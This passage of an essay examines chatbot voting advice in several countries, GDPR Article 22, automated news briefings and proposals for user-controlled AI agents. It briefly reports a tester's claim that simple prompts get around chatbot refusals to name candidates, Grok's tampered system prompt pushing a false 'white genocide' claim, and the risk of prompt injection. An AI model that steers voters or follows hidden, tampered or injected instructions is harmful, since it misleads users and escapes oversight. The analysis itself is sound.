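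Ten runs per profile are too few for precise percentages, and Liberties wants stricter regulation of chatbots. Still, failure in all ten runs is hard to dismiss. According to Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections*, the researchers found no evidence that anyone had engineered the imbalance, and suggested that Tisza's rapid rise after 2024 could be one cause. The models' training data would have contained much more about its older rivals. That would also explain why 96% of responses mentioned at least one party that wasn't on the ballot. In a follow-up to the Dutch test, chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones in the municipal elections of March 2026. Erikson attributes this to a lack of information about the local parties.

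In Denmark, researchers built fictitious voters from candidates' answers to a questionnaire. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended three parties far too often, one on the left, one in the centre and one on the right. Some models never put Venstre first, though it is one of the country's traditional large parties. This looks like the Dutch pattern, in which chatbots recommend a single party in place of the others in its part of the spectrum. If so, a test of whether chatbots lean left or right would miss much of the problem, because the errors on the two sides would partly cancel out.

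Whether a chatbot recommends anyone at all depends on which one a voter asks, and how. In January 2026, researchers in Spain submitted 1,220 requests for a party recommendation, such as which party to choose if housing was the voter's main concern. ChatGPT named a party in 43.2% of cases and Grok in 35.8%, while Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity refused more than 90% of the time, according to UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?*

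By the American midterms in November, ChatGPT was far more reserved. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) had 160 people in five states with close Senate races send it questions through their own accounts. CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT picked a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. A week after the election, the researchers asked which candidate the person should have voted for, and ChatGPT picked one in 34 of 616 answers. They can't tell whether the date or the past tense caused the change. Either way, the earlier restraint seems to have been a rule about upcoming votes.

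Another American test bypassed this restraint. The design studio Convovo used a connection meant for software developers to instruct Grok and an OpenAI model to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and the OpenAI model chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that ordinary users don't get such answers, and the consumer apps did refuse the same question. But Convovo's founder, Tapan Parikh, said that simple prompts could get around the refusals. The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races, so they can't both have been the better judge that Enoch's argument requires.

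In the Hungarian test, the chatbots often began by saying that they couldn't tell people how to vote, then ranked the parties anyway. Eva Simon suggests in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that this careful opening may make people trust the ranking more.

Brazil has tried to ban such advice. Under Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), companies that offer AI systems may not let them rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, even when a user asks. In April, The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported that chatbots were still answering such questions. For *Boca de IA* (2026), the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio tested seven chatbots before the rule and again two months after it. The average share of answers with some kind of ranking rose from 66% to 78%.

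The increase doesn't show that the rule backfired, because all of it came from Meta AI, which went from 0% to 100% after Meta replaced the model behind it. Without Meta AI, the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. Each chatbot also answered only about a dozen questions, and ITS Rio counted any ranking, whatever it was based on. For example, when asked who was the best candidate for president, Claude declined to choose and then listed the candidates with their standing in the polls. A voter might find that list useful, but it is very different from telling her how to vote.

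### If the advice were unbiased

Developers could fix much of this by giving chatbots the parties' current programmes, testing the chatbots with profiles like the Dutch ones, and correcting any party's unfair advantage. It would still be unclear whether a voter should let a chatbot decide how she votes.

Suppose the tenant agrees with party A about rents and with party B about schools and parks. A voting adviser could score each party by the share of her concerns that it satisfies:

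match = (weights of the issues on which she and the party agree) / (weights of all the issues)

If the three issues count equally, A scores 1/3 and B scores 2/3. If rents matter to her three times as much as each of the others, A scores 3/5 and B scores 2/5. An unbiased adviser can do this arithmetic perfectly, but the answer depends on the weights. An adviser that picks the weights decides for her what matters most in her city. It could ask her for them instead, but then she has to do that part herself, and she may not know her weights until she has thought about what each party would do. Liberties found that ChatGPT and Gemini seldom weighted issues and rarely accounted for whether a party could win enough votes to enter parliament, which a voter might care about more than a perfect match.

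In Howell's terms, a good matching service involves the milder kind of deference, in which the adviser applies values the voter already has. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University whom Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien interviewed, opposes even this. He says people should never delegate such an important decision to someone else, let alone a machine. That seems too strict, since it would also rule out voting the way a tenants' union recommends. But a union states its aims openly, and its members can argue with its leaders and replace them.

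A shared chatbot can also move an election in a way friends can't. Before local elections in Britain in May 2026, nearly 5% of voters had already used a chatbot to help them decide, Erikson reports. In a city with 100,000 voters, that would be 5,000 people. If each followed the advice of a different friend, and each friend was equally likely to recommend either of two candidates, one candidate would typically end up about 70 votes ahead. If all 5,000 followed a chatbot that recommended the same candidate to everyone, that candidate would lead by 5,000. An unbiased chatbot wouldn't steer everyone to the same candidate, but a small mistake about one candidate would affect everyone who asked.

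Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali consider the role of language models in democracy more generally in *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* (2024). Researchers had proposed using the models to summarise citizens' opinions, combine them, and even represent voters by predicting their preferences. Lazar and Manuali argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. They argue that some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, so a society that automates them loses something even if the decisions are just as good. People also disagree deeply and have unequal power, so they need fair and transparent procedures for settling their differences, and a model can't replace those procedures. But Lazar and Manuali think the models could do a lot of good in informal public life, where people look for information, form groups and hold their leaders to account.

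A tenant who asks a chatbot for voting advice still marks her own ballot, so the formal procedure stays intact. Lazar and Manuali's argument counts against her only if she copies the answer, because she then skips deciding for herself, which matters apart from the result. If she uses the chatbot to find out what the candidates have said about rents, she is doing what Lazar and Manuali recommend.

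Erikson worries that strict bans would hurt the people who most need help. Conventional voting aids mostly attract educated voters who already follow politics, whereas a chatbot will answer a basic question at any hour without making anyone feel stupid. Erikson would keep chatbots' voting advice available and have independent auditors check it. Audits could catch a repeat of the Dutch result, but they can't settle how much rents should matter to a voter. A rule that let chatbots make comparisons but not name a winner would protect most of what Erikson values. If courts read Brazil's rule as ITS Rio does, it may go too far, since even listing candidates in order of poll results would break it.

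### The values inside a news briefing

A news agent can influence its user's values without recommending a candidate. Suppose a council decides on the same evening to evict 40 families from an unsafe building and to raise the rubbish charge by £10 for 200,000 households. The agent would put the rubbish charge first if it ranked stories by the number of people affected, but the evictions first if it ranked them by how badly each person is affected. More facts about the council wouldn't show which order is right. That depends on how much a serious loss to a few people should count against a small loss to many, which moral philosophers still disagree about.

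The same is true of other words that sound descriptive. A briefing that calls the evictions "controversial" may be reporting that people disagree, but calling them "heavy-handed" is a judgment that the council did wrong. Whether coverage of the landlords was "fair" depends partly on how much attention their side deserves. Calling a story "outrageous" is a moral claim, because it means that people ought to be angry about it.

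Convovo's test found something similar at the search stage. Before choosing a candidate, the OpenAI model more often looked up positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok more often looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy. A voter could check every fact in either answer and still not notice that the model had selected the issues on which to compare the candidates. Readers can miss the same kind of selection when a news agent leaves out stories.

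CITP also repeatedly asked ChatGPT a set of news questions. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), and the average was about −0.9. That doesn't prove the answers were unfair, because accurate news can favour one side. Anyone correcting the slant would first have to decide what a fair answer was, which is partly a question of values too.

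Readers have always accepted such judgements from newspaper editors, mostly without harm. Howell helps explain why. He says he can act on his wife's judgement and wear the shirt she recommends without believing that it really looks best. The tenant can likewise read the rubbish story first without believing that it matters more than the evictions. The trouble starts if, after a year of briefings, she comes to believe that rubbish charges are the city's main problem and can give no reason except that they were always at the top.

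An agent that learns her values and ranks stories by them does in a sense solve this, because she would be deferring to her own values. But she usually can't see which values it has learned or how it weighs them, and Howell thinks that kind of ignorance makes deference more troubling. The values may also be out of date. If she wrote her instructions before her neighbour's eviction changed her mind about housing, she is like Howell's man with amnesia, taking moral guidance from her former self.

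### Asking for reasons instead of verdicts

The simplest way to avoid the objection is to ask for reasons. If the agent tells the tenant that a rent cap protects people who can't afford to move, and she finds that convincing, her belief rests on that reason and no longer on the agent. She can test this by trying to defend her view without mentioning where she got it. She may still be wrong, but Howell doesn't think people who reason their way to a mistake share the failing of those who defer.

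Lists of reasons can mislead as well. An agent that gives four good arguments for the cap and one weak one against it has more or less given a verdict. It helps to let each side make its own case. Before the German election of February 2025, Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers launched Wahl.Chat, a chatbot that answers questions about the parties from their manifestos. It attributes each claim to the party that made it and tells the user when it can't find a party's position. The tenant could similarly ask for the landlords' association's best argument, in the association's own words and with a link.

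Explanations of unfamiliar terms are safer still. Zhu points out that people who don't understand a statement in a voting aid often click an answer at random. In his research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot that explained the terms, and to feel better informed afterwards, though feeling informed is weak evidence of being informed. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped to build a more cautious Dutch version, in which researchers write all the explanations in advance. It can answer fewer questions, but its users don't depend on explanations that a model generates on the spot.

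The tenant can have stories ordered by a rule that she can state and check, such as deadlines first, then decisions that could make someone lose their home, then everything else by the number of people affected. The rule still contains a value judgement, but it is her own, and she can change it. She can also ask the agent to include words like "outrageous" in its summaries only when it names the person who used them.

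She can also listen to the agent's opinion. As a tenant, she gains from the cap, so she has the kind of bias that leads Sliwa's conscientious person to ask for advice. She could decide what she thinks first and then ask for the best objection to it. If the agent reminds her of the retired couple with one flat, she can weigh their situation for herself.

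## Article 22 of the GDPR and the right to a human decision

Some people would object to a machine's verdict even if it came with good reasons, because they think a human should have decided. European law partly supports this view. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The lawmakers were thinking of credit and hiring rather than news, and their examples were recruitment without any human involvement and software that refuses an online loan application.

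### What Article 22 requires

When a tenant applies for a subsidised flat and the city's scoring software rejects her, Article 22 protects her only if the city used her personal data and the software decided alone. A clerk who approves every result without looking doesn't count as human involvement. According to guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a reviewer has to consider the case and have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

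The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect. Losing a state benefit is a legal effect, and failing to get a loan or a job can be similarly significant, so losing a flat would almost certainly qualify. Under the guidance, most targeted advertising would not, though an advert for high-interest loans might if the advertiser knowingly aimed it at someone in financial trouble.

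Even then, an organisation may automate the decision in three cases:

- the decision is necessary for making or carrying out a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions.

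Article 22 often allows a machine to decide and lets the person affected bring in a human afterwards. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues that human and machine decisions are harder to separate than they look, and that the real dispute over any right to a human decision is about when a human gets involved.

### The SCHUFA ruling

Often one company produces a score and another acts on it, and each can say that the other made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a case in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave that person a poor score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it outlined its method but treated the weights it gave to different facts as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

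The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects.

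The EU's Court of Justice didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a credit score for Article 22 to apply. A lender that refuses everyone below a fixed score clearly relies on it enough, but one that treats the score as one factor among six may not. In a related case in 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Under both rulings, it matters how much weight people actually give the score. This is important for AI agents because many of them give advice that somebody else acts on, and a company can't escape Article 22 just by calling its output a recommendation.

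### Amendments that Parliament has yet to consider

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposed text sets out when organisations may automate significant decisions and no longer describes a right. It also loosens the contract exception. At present, a bank may struggle to show that automating a loan decision is necessary when an employee could have assessed the application. Under the amendment, the fact that an employee could have done so wouldn't count against the bank.

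EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the change moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi policy officer Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warned in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that companies could justify automation simply by building a business model that depends on it.

The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have changed their position on this more than once. Their first compromise appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They returned to the subject in a May draft, and Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that its explanatory text again described a right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. In the June draft, published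 as the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), they kept that description but also accepted the looser contract test. They added that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

The governments agreed their position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes its main changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22, so the June wording may not be final. Parliament has to adopt its own position before the two sides can negotiate. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) shows that the talks were still waiting for Parliament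 in late November. The original Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

The looser test would matter more to borrowers than to news readers, because someone who orders an automated briefing has little basis for objecting that a person could have written it.

### Why a human should decide

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. One conscientious person discovered the mistake only by looking into it. The story suggests a human decision protects people from errors.

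Huq counters that people make mistakes too. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective tool that predicted which water pipes were defective. The people who took over found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Human biases can also be harder to find and remove than faults in software.

This is a good argument against having humans make every decision, but a weaker one against letting people ask for a human review. Suppose software handles 1,000 housing applications and wrongly rejects 50 people, with no other errors. A human reviewer would correct 60% of the wrong decisions but spoil 10% of the right ones. If the reviewer goes through all 1,000, the number of errors rises to

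(50 − 30) + 95 = 115

Now suppose that the reviewer sees only the cases of people who complain, and that 40 of the 50 do so, along with 60 whom the software rightly rejected. The number of errors falls to

(50 − 24) + 6 = 32

The numbers are invented, but the reviewer does better in the second case because applicants know things about themselves that the software has no data on, and the files they complain about are the most likely to contain a mistake.

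A second ground is that people deserve reasons. An applicant who learns why the city rejected her can correct a false record or apply again with better documents. Huq points out that governments often give no reasons when police stop people in the street, the US Supreme Court declines to hear appeals or legislatures pass sweeping laws. But a court can later make a police officer justify a stop, and people whose appeal the Supreme Court won't hear usually have a reasoned judgment from a lower court.

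A machine could in principle give reasons too. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system actually used their data. The case concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. But a language model can write a fluent reason for a decision even if that reason had nothing to do with it, as officials sometimes do.

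Others appeal to dignity. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer and former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, argued in 2023 for recognising a right to a human decision in international human rights law. The usual argument is that an applicant whose home depends on a score has reason to feel that nobody treated her as a person. Huq thinks dignity may be a reason to prefer the machine. With a human decision, she may have to discuss her failings with a powerful stranger who may dislike her or hurry through her case. He also suspects that the wish for human contact is partly habit, and that today's children will find automated decisions ordinary. If people differ about which is more humiliating, it is probably best to let them choose.

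In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas argues that debates about AI judges concentrate too much on results and neglect explainability, answerability and reciprocity. A human judge, unlike a machine, lives under the same laws as the defendant and could one day be on trial herself. Tasioulas doesn't rule out replacing judges with AI, but he thinks something could be lost even if the verdicts were just as good. Reciprocity seems most important where one person condemns another, as in a criminal trial. It seems much less important in an office where a clerk processes 200 forms a day and never meets an applicant.

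Accountability means that someone can be called on to defend a decision and take the blame if it was wrong. The case of SCHUFA and the lender shows how easily accountability can be lost when two organisations share a decision. But people can answer for decisions they didn't personally make. A city could name an official who must defend its housing software's decisions and correct its mistakes, without deciding each application.

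### Better machines or more human involvement

Huq concludes that none of the grounds he considers supports a general right to a human decision. He proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would take in due process, privacy and equality. In statistics, a score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. Let S be the software's estimate of the chance that an applicant will fall behind with the rent, and let Y = 1 mean that she does. The software is calibrated if

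P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

for every score s. Of the applicants to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% should fall behind.

Calibration in this sense gives people limited protection. If 20% of applicants fall behind on rent, software that gives everybody a score of 20% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a reliable tenant from an unreliable one. Scores can also be right on average but too high for one ethnic group and too low for another. Most of the protection would therefore come from the other values Huq includes, and from whoever checks that the software respects them.

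He also limits his argument to governments that hand out benefits or use force, and he would keep machines away from ethical judgements and from questions with nothing suitable to predict. If no good measure of job performance exists, for example, a machine shouldn't evaluate the employees. A news agent easily crosses these limits. It can predict which stories the tenant will open, and anyone can check the prediction. But later events won't confirm whether the eviction of 40 families matters more than a higher rubbish charge for everyone, so calibration can't make the agent's ranking right.

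In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's conclusion. He expects that people, some of whom now wait years for an official ruling, may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. He notes that eBay resolves disputes with an automated tool, and that customers who have used it are more likely to return than those who have never had a dispute. That may be partly because frequent traders have more disputes. eBay customers who dislike the tool can also shop elsewhere, while people who need the city's housing office have no alternative.

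The legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl is just as critical of the right but draws a different lesson. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) considers its proposed purposes, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has failed to achieve any of them. He wants the law to protect human agency by involving people "before, after, and above the loop", where the loop is the process that produces each decision. In earlier work on software that manages employees, he and his colleagues used similar terms for consulting workers before an employer introduces a system, letting them request a review of its decisions, and assessing its overall effects.

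His verdict on Article 22 seems too harsh, since the SCHUFA ruling gave borrowers a claim against the company that scores them. But he is right that human review may achieve little. The people in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments usually followed a chatbot's wrong answers, even without time pressure. A clerk with 200 recommendations to approve by the end of the day is unlikely to be more careful.

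His scheme also suits a news agent better than having a human editor in the loop. The tenant could confirm how the agent has interpreted her request before it starts work. Afterwards she could ask the company to explain why a story was missing, and outside auditors could test the agent for omissions that no single reader would notice.

### A right, a freedom and a duty

People who argue about handing decisions to machines often confuse a right to a human decision with a freedom to delegate or a duty to decide for oneself. A right to a human decision is a claim against somebody else. If a tenant has this right, the city must let a person consider her application. A freedom to delegate means that others may not stop her from letting a machine make her own decisions, such as what to read at breakfast. A duty to decide for herself would forbid her to hand those decisions over, even if she wanted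 to and nobody else objected.

Article 22 puts obligations on organisations, not on the people it protects, and it lets a tenant accept an automated decision about herself if she explicitly consents. She can therefore let an AI agent choose all her news and still insist, without contradicting herself, that a person at the housing office read her application. The right to a human decision protects her without restricting her own choices, so it doesn't imply that she shouldn't get her news from an agent.

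A duty to decide for oneself needs a separate argument. One could draw on Kant's criticism of people too lazy to use their own understanding, or on a voter's responsibility to those who will live under the winner. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person who gladly stops choosing loses some of her autonomy. These are reasons for her to think about how she lives, but they hardly justify a law requiring her to read a newspaper.

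### The reader, the person in the story and the publisher left out

Article 22 doesn't give the tenant a right to a human decision about most omissions from her briefing. The agent uses her data to decide what she sees, but missing a football result, for example, doesn't affect her significantly.

The notice about the subsidised flats is a harder case, because missing it may hurt her as much as a rejection. As in SCHUFA, somebody draws strongly on what the agent produces, but here it is the tenant herself. The lender in SCHUFA was deciding about another person, whereas she is making her own decision without a fact she needed. Even if a court extended Article 22 to cover her, the company could probably rely on her contract or, if she had given it, her explicit consent. She could then ask someone at the company to look into the missing notice, but the deadline would already have passed.

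The moral grounds don't give her a claim to a human editor either. The agent isn't judging her, so reciprocity is barely relevant. She does have a claim to a reasonably reliable service and to an answer from the company when the service fails.

A person who appears in a story can suffer much more from it than a reader can. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his sons. The complaint relied on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. Article 22 would have fit poorly, because a false story about someone isn't in itself a decision about him.

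An AI agent's news search can lead to a decision covered by Article 22. Suppose a letting agency has an AI agent search the news for each applicant's name and label the applicant "safe" or "risky". The agency then rejects nearly everyone labelled "risky". The AI agent gives one woman that label because a local site quoted her at a rent protest. Her case is close to SCHUFA, and the label may count as a decision even though an employee issues the rejection. The moral grounds for a human decision also support her. The AI agent could have confused her with somebody of the same name, and nobody has told her the reason or asked for her side.

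Article 22 doesn't apply to the tenant if she reads about the same protest in her briefing and thinks less of the woman, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. The company behind the agent can't use that exemption. It might claim the special treatment that EU countries give to journalism, but it is far from clear that sending automated briefings would qualify.

The woman still has a moral complaint if the briefing calls her protest "aggressive" when no reporter used the word. If a local reporter had chosen it, she could ring and argue with someone who has to go on living among the people they write about. Here, no person chose the word, so she has nobody to ring. The company can't restore that relationship, but it can give her a person to complain to who has the power to correct the briefing and warn the readers who received it.

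The publisher of the two-person site has the weakest claim under Article 22. The GDPR protects people, not companies, and an agent that passes over a website isn't usually making a decision about its owners based on their personal data. A reporter who publishes alone under her own name could bring a case if a low rating cost her most of her income, but she would probably struggle. A 2019 EU regulation on online platforms fits her problem better, because it requires search engines to disclose the main factors behind their rankings. The Digital Omnibus would repeal parts of that regulation, as the Council of the EU notes in its June draft. Publishers that have told AI companies to stay away, by contrast, want the agent to leave them out.

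The site has no moral right to demand that a human choose its articles. Human editors and readers have always ignored small outlets, and nobody thinks they owe each one a hearing. But one reader who ignores the site deprives it of a single visit, whereas a model behind thousands of briefings can deprive it of most of its audience. If that model rates the site as unreliable only because it has never encountered the name, the owners should be able to find out and contest the rating. A human at the company would have to consider their objection, though the model could keep making the daily selection.

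### When the decision affects somebody else

Under Article 22, explicit consent has to come from the person the decision is about, so the tenant can waive only her own right to a human decision.

Suppose a tenants' union can afford lawyers for five of the 40 families facing eviction. Its chair gives an AI agent the local news coverage and a letter from each family and asks it to pick the five. She can't give out these places as freely as she chooses her own reading, though the two tasks may feel alike to her. In both, the agent reads a pile of material and tells her what matters most. But each family can reasonably expect her to consider its letter and give a reason if she turns it down. Article 22 could also apply, because the GDPR's household exemption doesn't cover a union's work and going without a lawyer may mean losing a home.

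She could ask all 40 families to consent. But if refusing means getting no help, their consent would hardly be free, and the GDPR wouldn't recognise it. It would be better to let the agent summarise the letters and sort them by court date, then read the letters herself, which would take an evening. If there were 4,000 letters, she couldn't read them all, so she might publish the criteria, let the agent apply them, and have people review the cases of families who object.

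Reading the news also affects others, but usually much less directly. If the tenant relies on a poor briefing when she votes, she makes a bad result for her neighbours very slightly more likely. That doesn't give them a right to have her read the newspaper, because she has no more power over them than they have over her. A councillor who relies on the same briefing to decide on the evictions has more power over others than they have over him, as do judges and newspaper editors. The more a reader's decisions determine what happens to other people, the less of the judging she may hand over merely for convenience.

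### A feed without profiling

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does more for readers, though it doesn't involve a human editor. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated analysis of things like a person's interests and behaviour. On Facebook, this might show posts from the accounts a user follows, with the newest first. Software still arranges the posts, but the user can choose how, and the ordering rule is simple enough to check.

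The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court because the option of a feed without profiling was hard to find on Facebook and Instagram. Users who chose it could find themselves back in the profiled feed after reopening the app. On 2 October 2025, four weeks before the Dutch general election, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to stop undoing people's choices. The order covered users in the Netherlands and gave Meta two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

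The rule was written for feeds and search results and may not cover an assistant that sends one person a briefing. But readers of briefings need the same protection. If the tenant tells her agent to stop ranking stories by what she has opened before, and it starts again after an update, she has lost her choice as the Facebook user did. She is also less likely to notice, because a briefing has no button that shows which version she is getting.

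A briefing without profiling could list everything the council published that day, or the top five stories from a newspaper the reader names. Without information about the courier's diesel van, an agent could have warned him about the new charge only by sending him every council decision, most of which he would have skipped. The Digital Services Act requires companies to offer the plain version but lets people choose the profiled one. The courier could have kept his personalised briefing and looked through the plain list once a month, which would still have given him about two months to find another van.

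## The proposal for AI agents that serve only their user

A reader who can choose between a plain briefing and a profiled one still depends on the company to carry out her choice, and a company's control over its AI system can quickly go wrong. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions that people post on the social network X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had only asked for a player's statistics.

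xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 that morning to Grok's system prompt, the instructions that a company gives its chatbot and that users normally don't see. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, the change had bypassed the company's usual review. xAI promised extra checks and a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

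People noticed because the instruction was so clumsy. Suppose instead that the tenant's briefing includes a story critical of property developers on 20% of mornings, and somebody changes the agent's instructions so that it does so on only 15%. Over 30 mornings she should expect 4.5 of these stories instead of 6. But chance alone typically moves the count by about

√(30 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 2.2

in either direction. She would have to count for about a year before she had good reason to suspect anything, and even then the developers might simply have behaved better. An auditor who sent the agent 10,000 similar requests would expect about 1,500 critical stories instead of 2,000, with chance accounting for only about 40 of the difference.

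Users can't learn much about an agent's instructions by asking it. Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject, according to SpaceDaily. Grok also denied being programmed to promote any such idea, eWeek reports. The denial may have been accurate if xAI had already reversed the change, but a user couldn't tell.

xAI also began to publish Grok's instructions so that the public could review every change, as IT-Online reports. This is a real improvement, but it didn't prevent the next failure. In July, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its instructions. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR for *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. People who read the instructions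 therefore can't be sure what effect they will have. A company can also change the model itself, which no published prompt would show.

The philosopher Seth Lazar had described this weakness a year earlier in *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024). He imagined a billionaire who buys the company behind people's AI companions and has them quietly nudge users towards his politics. But even if everyone at Meta means well, its planned fee on purchases made through Muse could lead the agent to serve the company's interests as well as the user's.

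### Attention guardians

Lazar's remedy is an "attention guardian", an agent that filters what reaches a person according to values she has discussed with it. He contrasts it with the recommender systems that choose posts for social media feeds. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, explain that a recommender on a large platform collects some candidate posts and then gives each a score, which is roughly

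score = w₁ × predicted engagement + w₂ × quality ratings + w₃ × fit with platform rules

The platform sets the weights and predicts engagement by recording what huge numbers of people click on and linger over. A small rival without those records can't compete. The records also show only revealed preferences, or what people choose from the options they happen to notice. Lazar and colleagues care more about considered preferences, or what people would choose with enough information, better options and enough self-control. For example, many people complain about how angry the internet is but still click on the angry posts.

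A language model can tell what an article is about by processing its text, without knowing who else clicked on it. A guardian built on one could therefore work without mass surveillance and outside the big platforms. It would need four parts:

- a profile of the user's preferences and values, in words that she can read and correct;
- a record of what it has already shown her;
- a way to find new items;
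- a model that uses all of this to rank them.

A recommender would send the nurse more stories about royal divorces, whereas a guardian would ask what she prefers and learn that it is news about hospital funding. If a royal story still appeared, she could ask the guardian why and change the sentence in her profile that had caused it. Lanier would say the nurse had turned her agent into a tool, and she would probably be happy with that.

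What people say they want can also differ from their considered preferences. The courier asked for "no politics" without the information he needed to form a good preference. A guardian would have to ask better questions than "What are you interested in?", such as whether he would want to know about a council decision that made his van more expensive to run.

Lazar and colleagues accept that such questions are a burden and say there is no easy solution. Only a small minority of people use the controls on existing feeds. The researchers also take seriously the danger of prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in a web page and the agent follows them. A hijacked guardian would be especially dangerous because it holds a detailed description of its user. They are less worried that people will use guardians to avoid every opposing view, since people can already do that online and most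 don't.

The proposal's supporters also expect central control over attention to weaken if everyone has their own agent. Platform owners would probably lose some power, but agents that run on the same few models would still share blind spots, however faithfully each follows its user's wishes.

### Platform agents and agent advocates

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, extend the argument from feeds to everything people do online. They ask whether an intermediary represents one party or mediates between several, whose interests it serves, and how far it determines what the parties can do. A lawyer, for example, should represent one party. Today's platforms mediate between users, sellers and publishers, serve their own interests, and set the terms for everyone.

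A platform agent is an AI agent that continues this business. Kapoor and colleagues expect four harms from it. The first is closer surveillance. Targeted advertising works on averages and barely affects most individuals, but an agent that has handled someone's email and shopping for years could know her as well as a close friend. Its owner could use that knowledge to manipulate her. The second is control over markets. People who stop comparing products won't notice when the agent favours its owner's products or those of a paying partner. Switching to a rival also becomes harder as the agent learns more about them, because the rival would start out knowing nothing.

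The third harm matters most for news. People who use several social networks and websites can still piece together a varied picture of events. If a single agent reads everything for them, its owner controls both what they see and how the agent presents it. The agent could also express approval or disapproval of their tastes, which might gradually change what they want. Finally, a platform could build its rules, fair or not, into the agent and prevent people from doing things it disapproves of.

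Kapoor and colleagues support these predictions mostly with the past conduct of platforms. They were right that platforms would find users quickly, as Meta did with Muse. Whether the harms follow is less clear, partly because biased selection is hard to detect from outside.

Their alternative is the agent advocate, which its user controls and which acts only in her interests. It would run on her own device or in an encrypted private cloud, and she could see what it did and what data it collected. Small companies could build advocates on top of models from OpenAI or Anthropic, but Kapoor and colleagues think this is too fragile, because those companies could change their terms at any time. They propose instead that:

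- governments fund capable open models, which anyone can download and run, and affordable computing power to run them on;
- developers agree on common standards, including credentials that identify an agent and who answers for it, and clearing houses that check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion;
- regulators stop platforms from blocking users' agents and make sure people can take their data to a rival.

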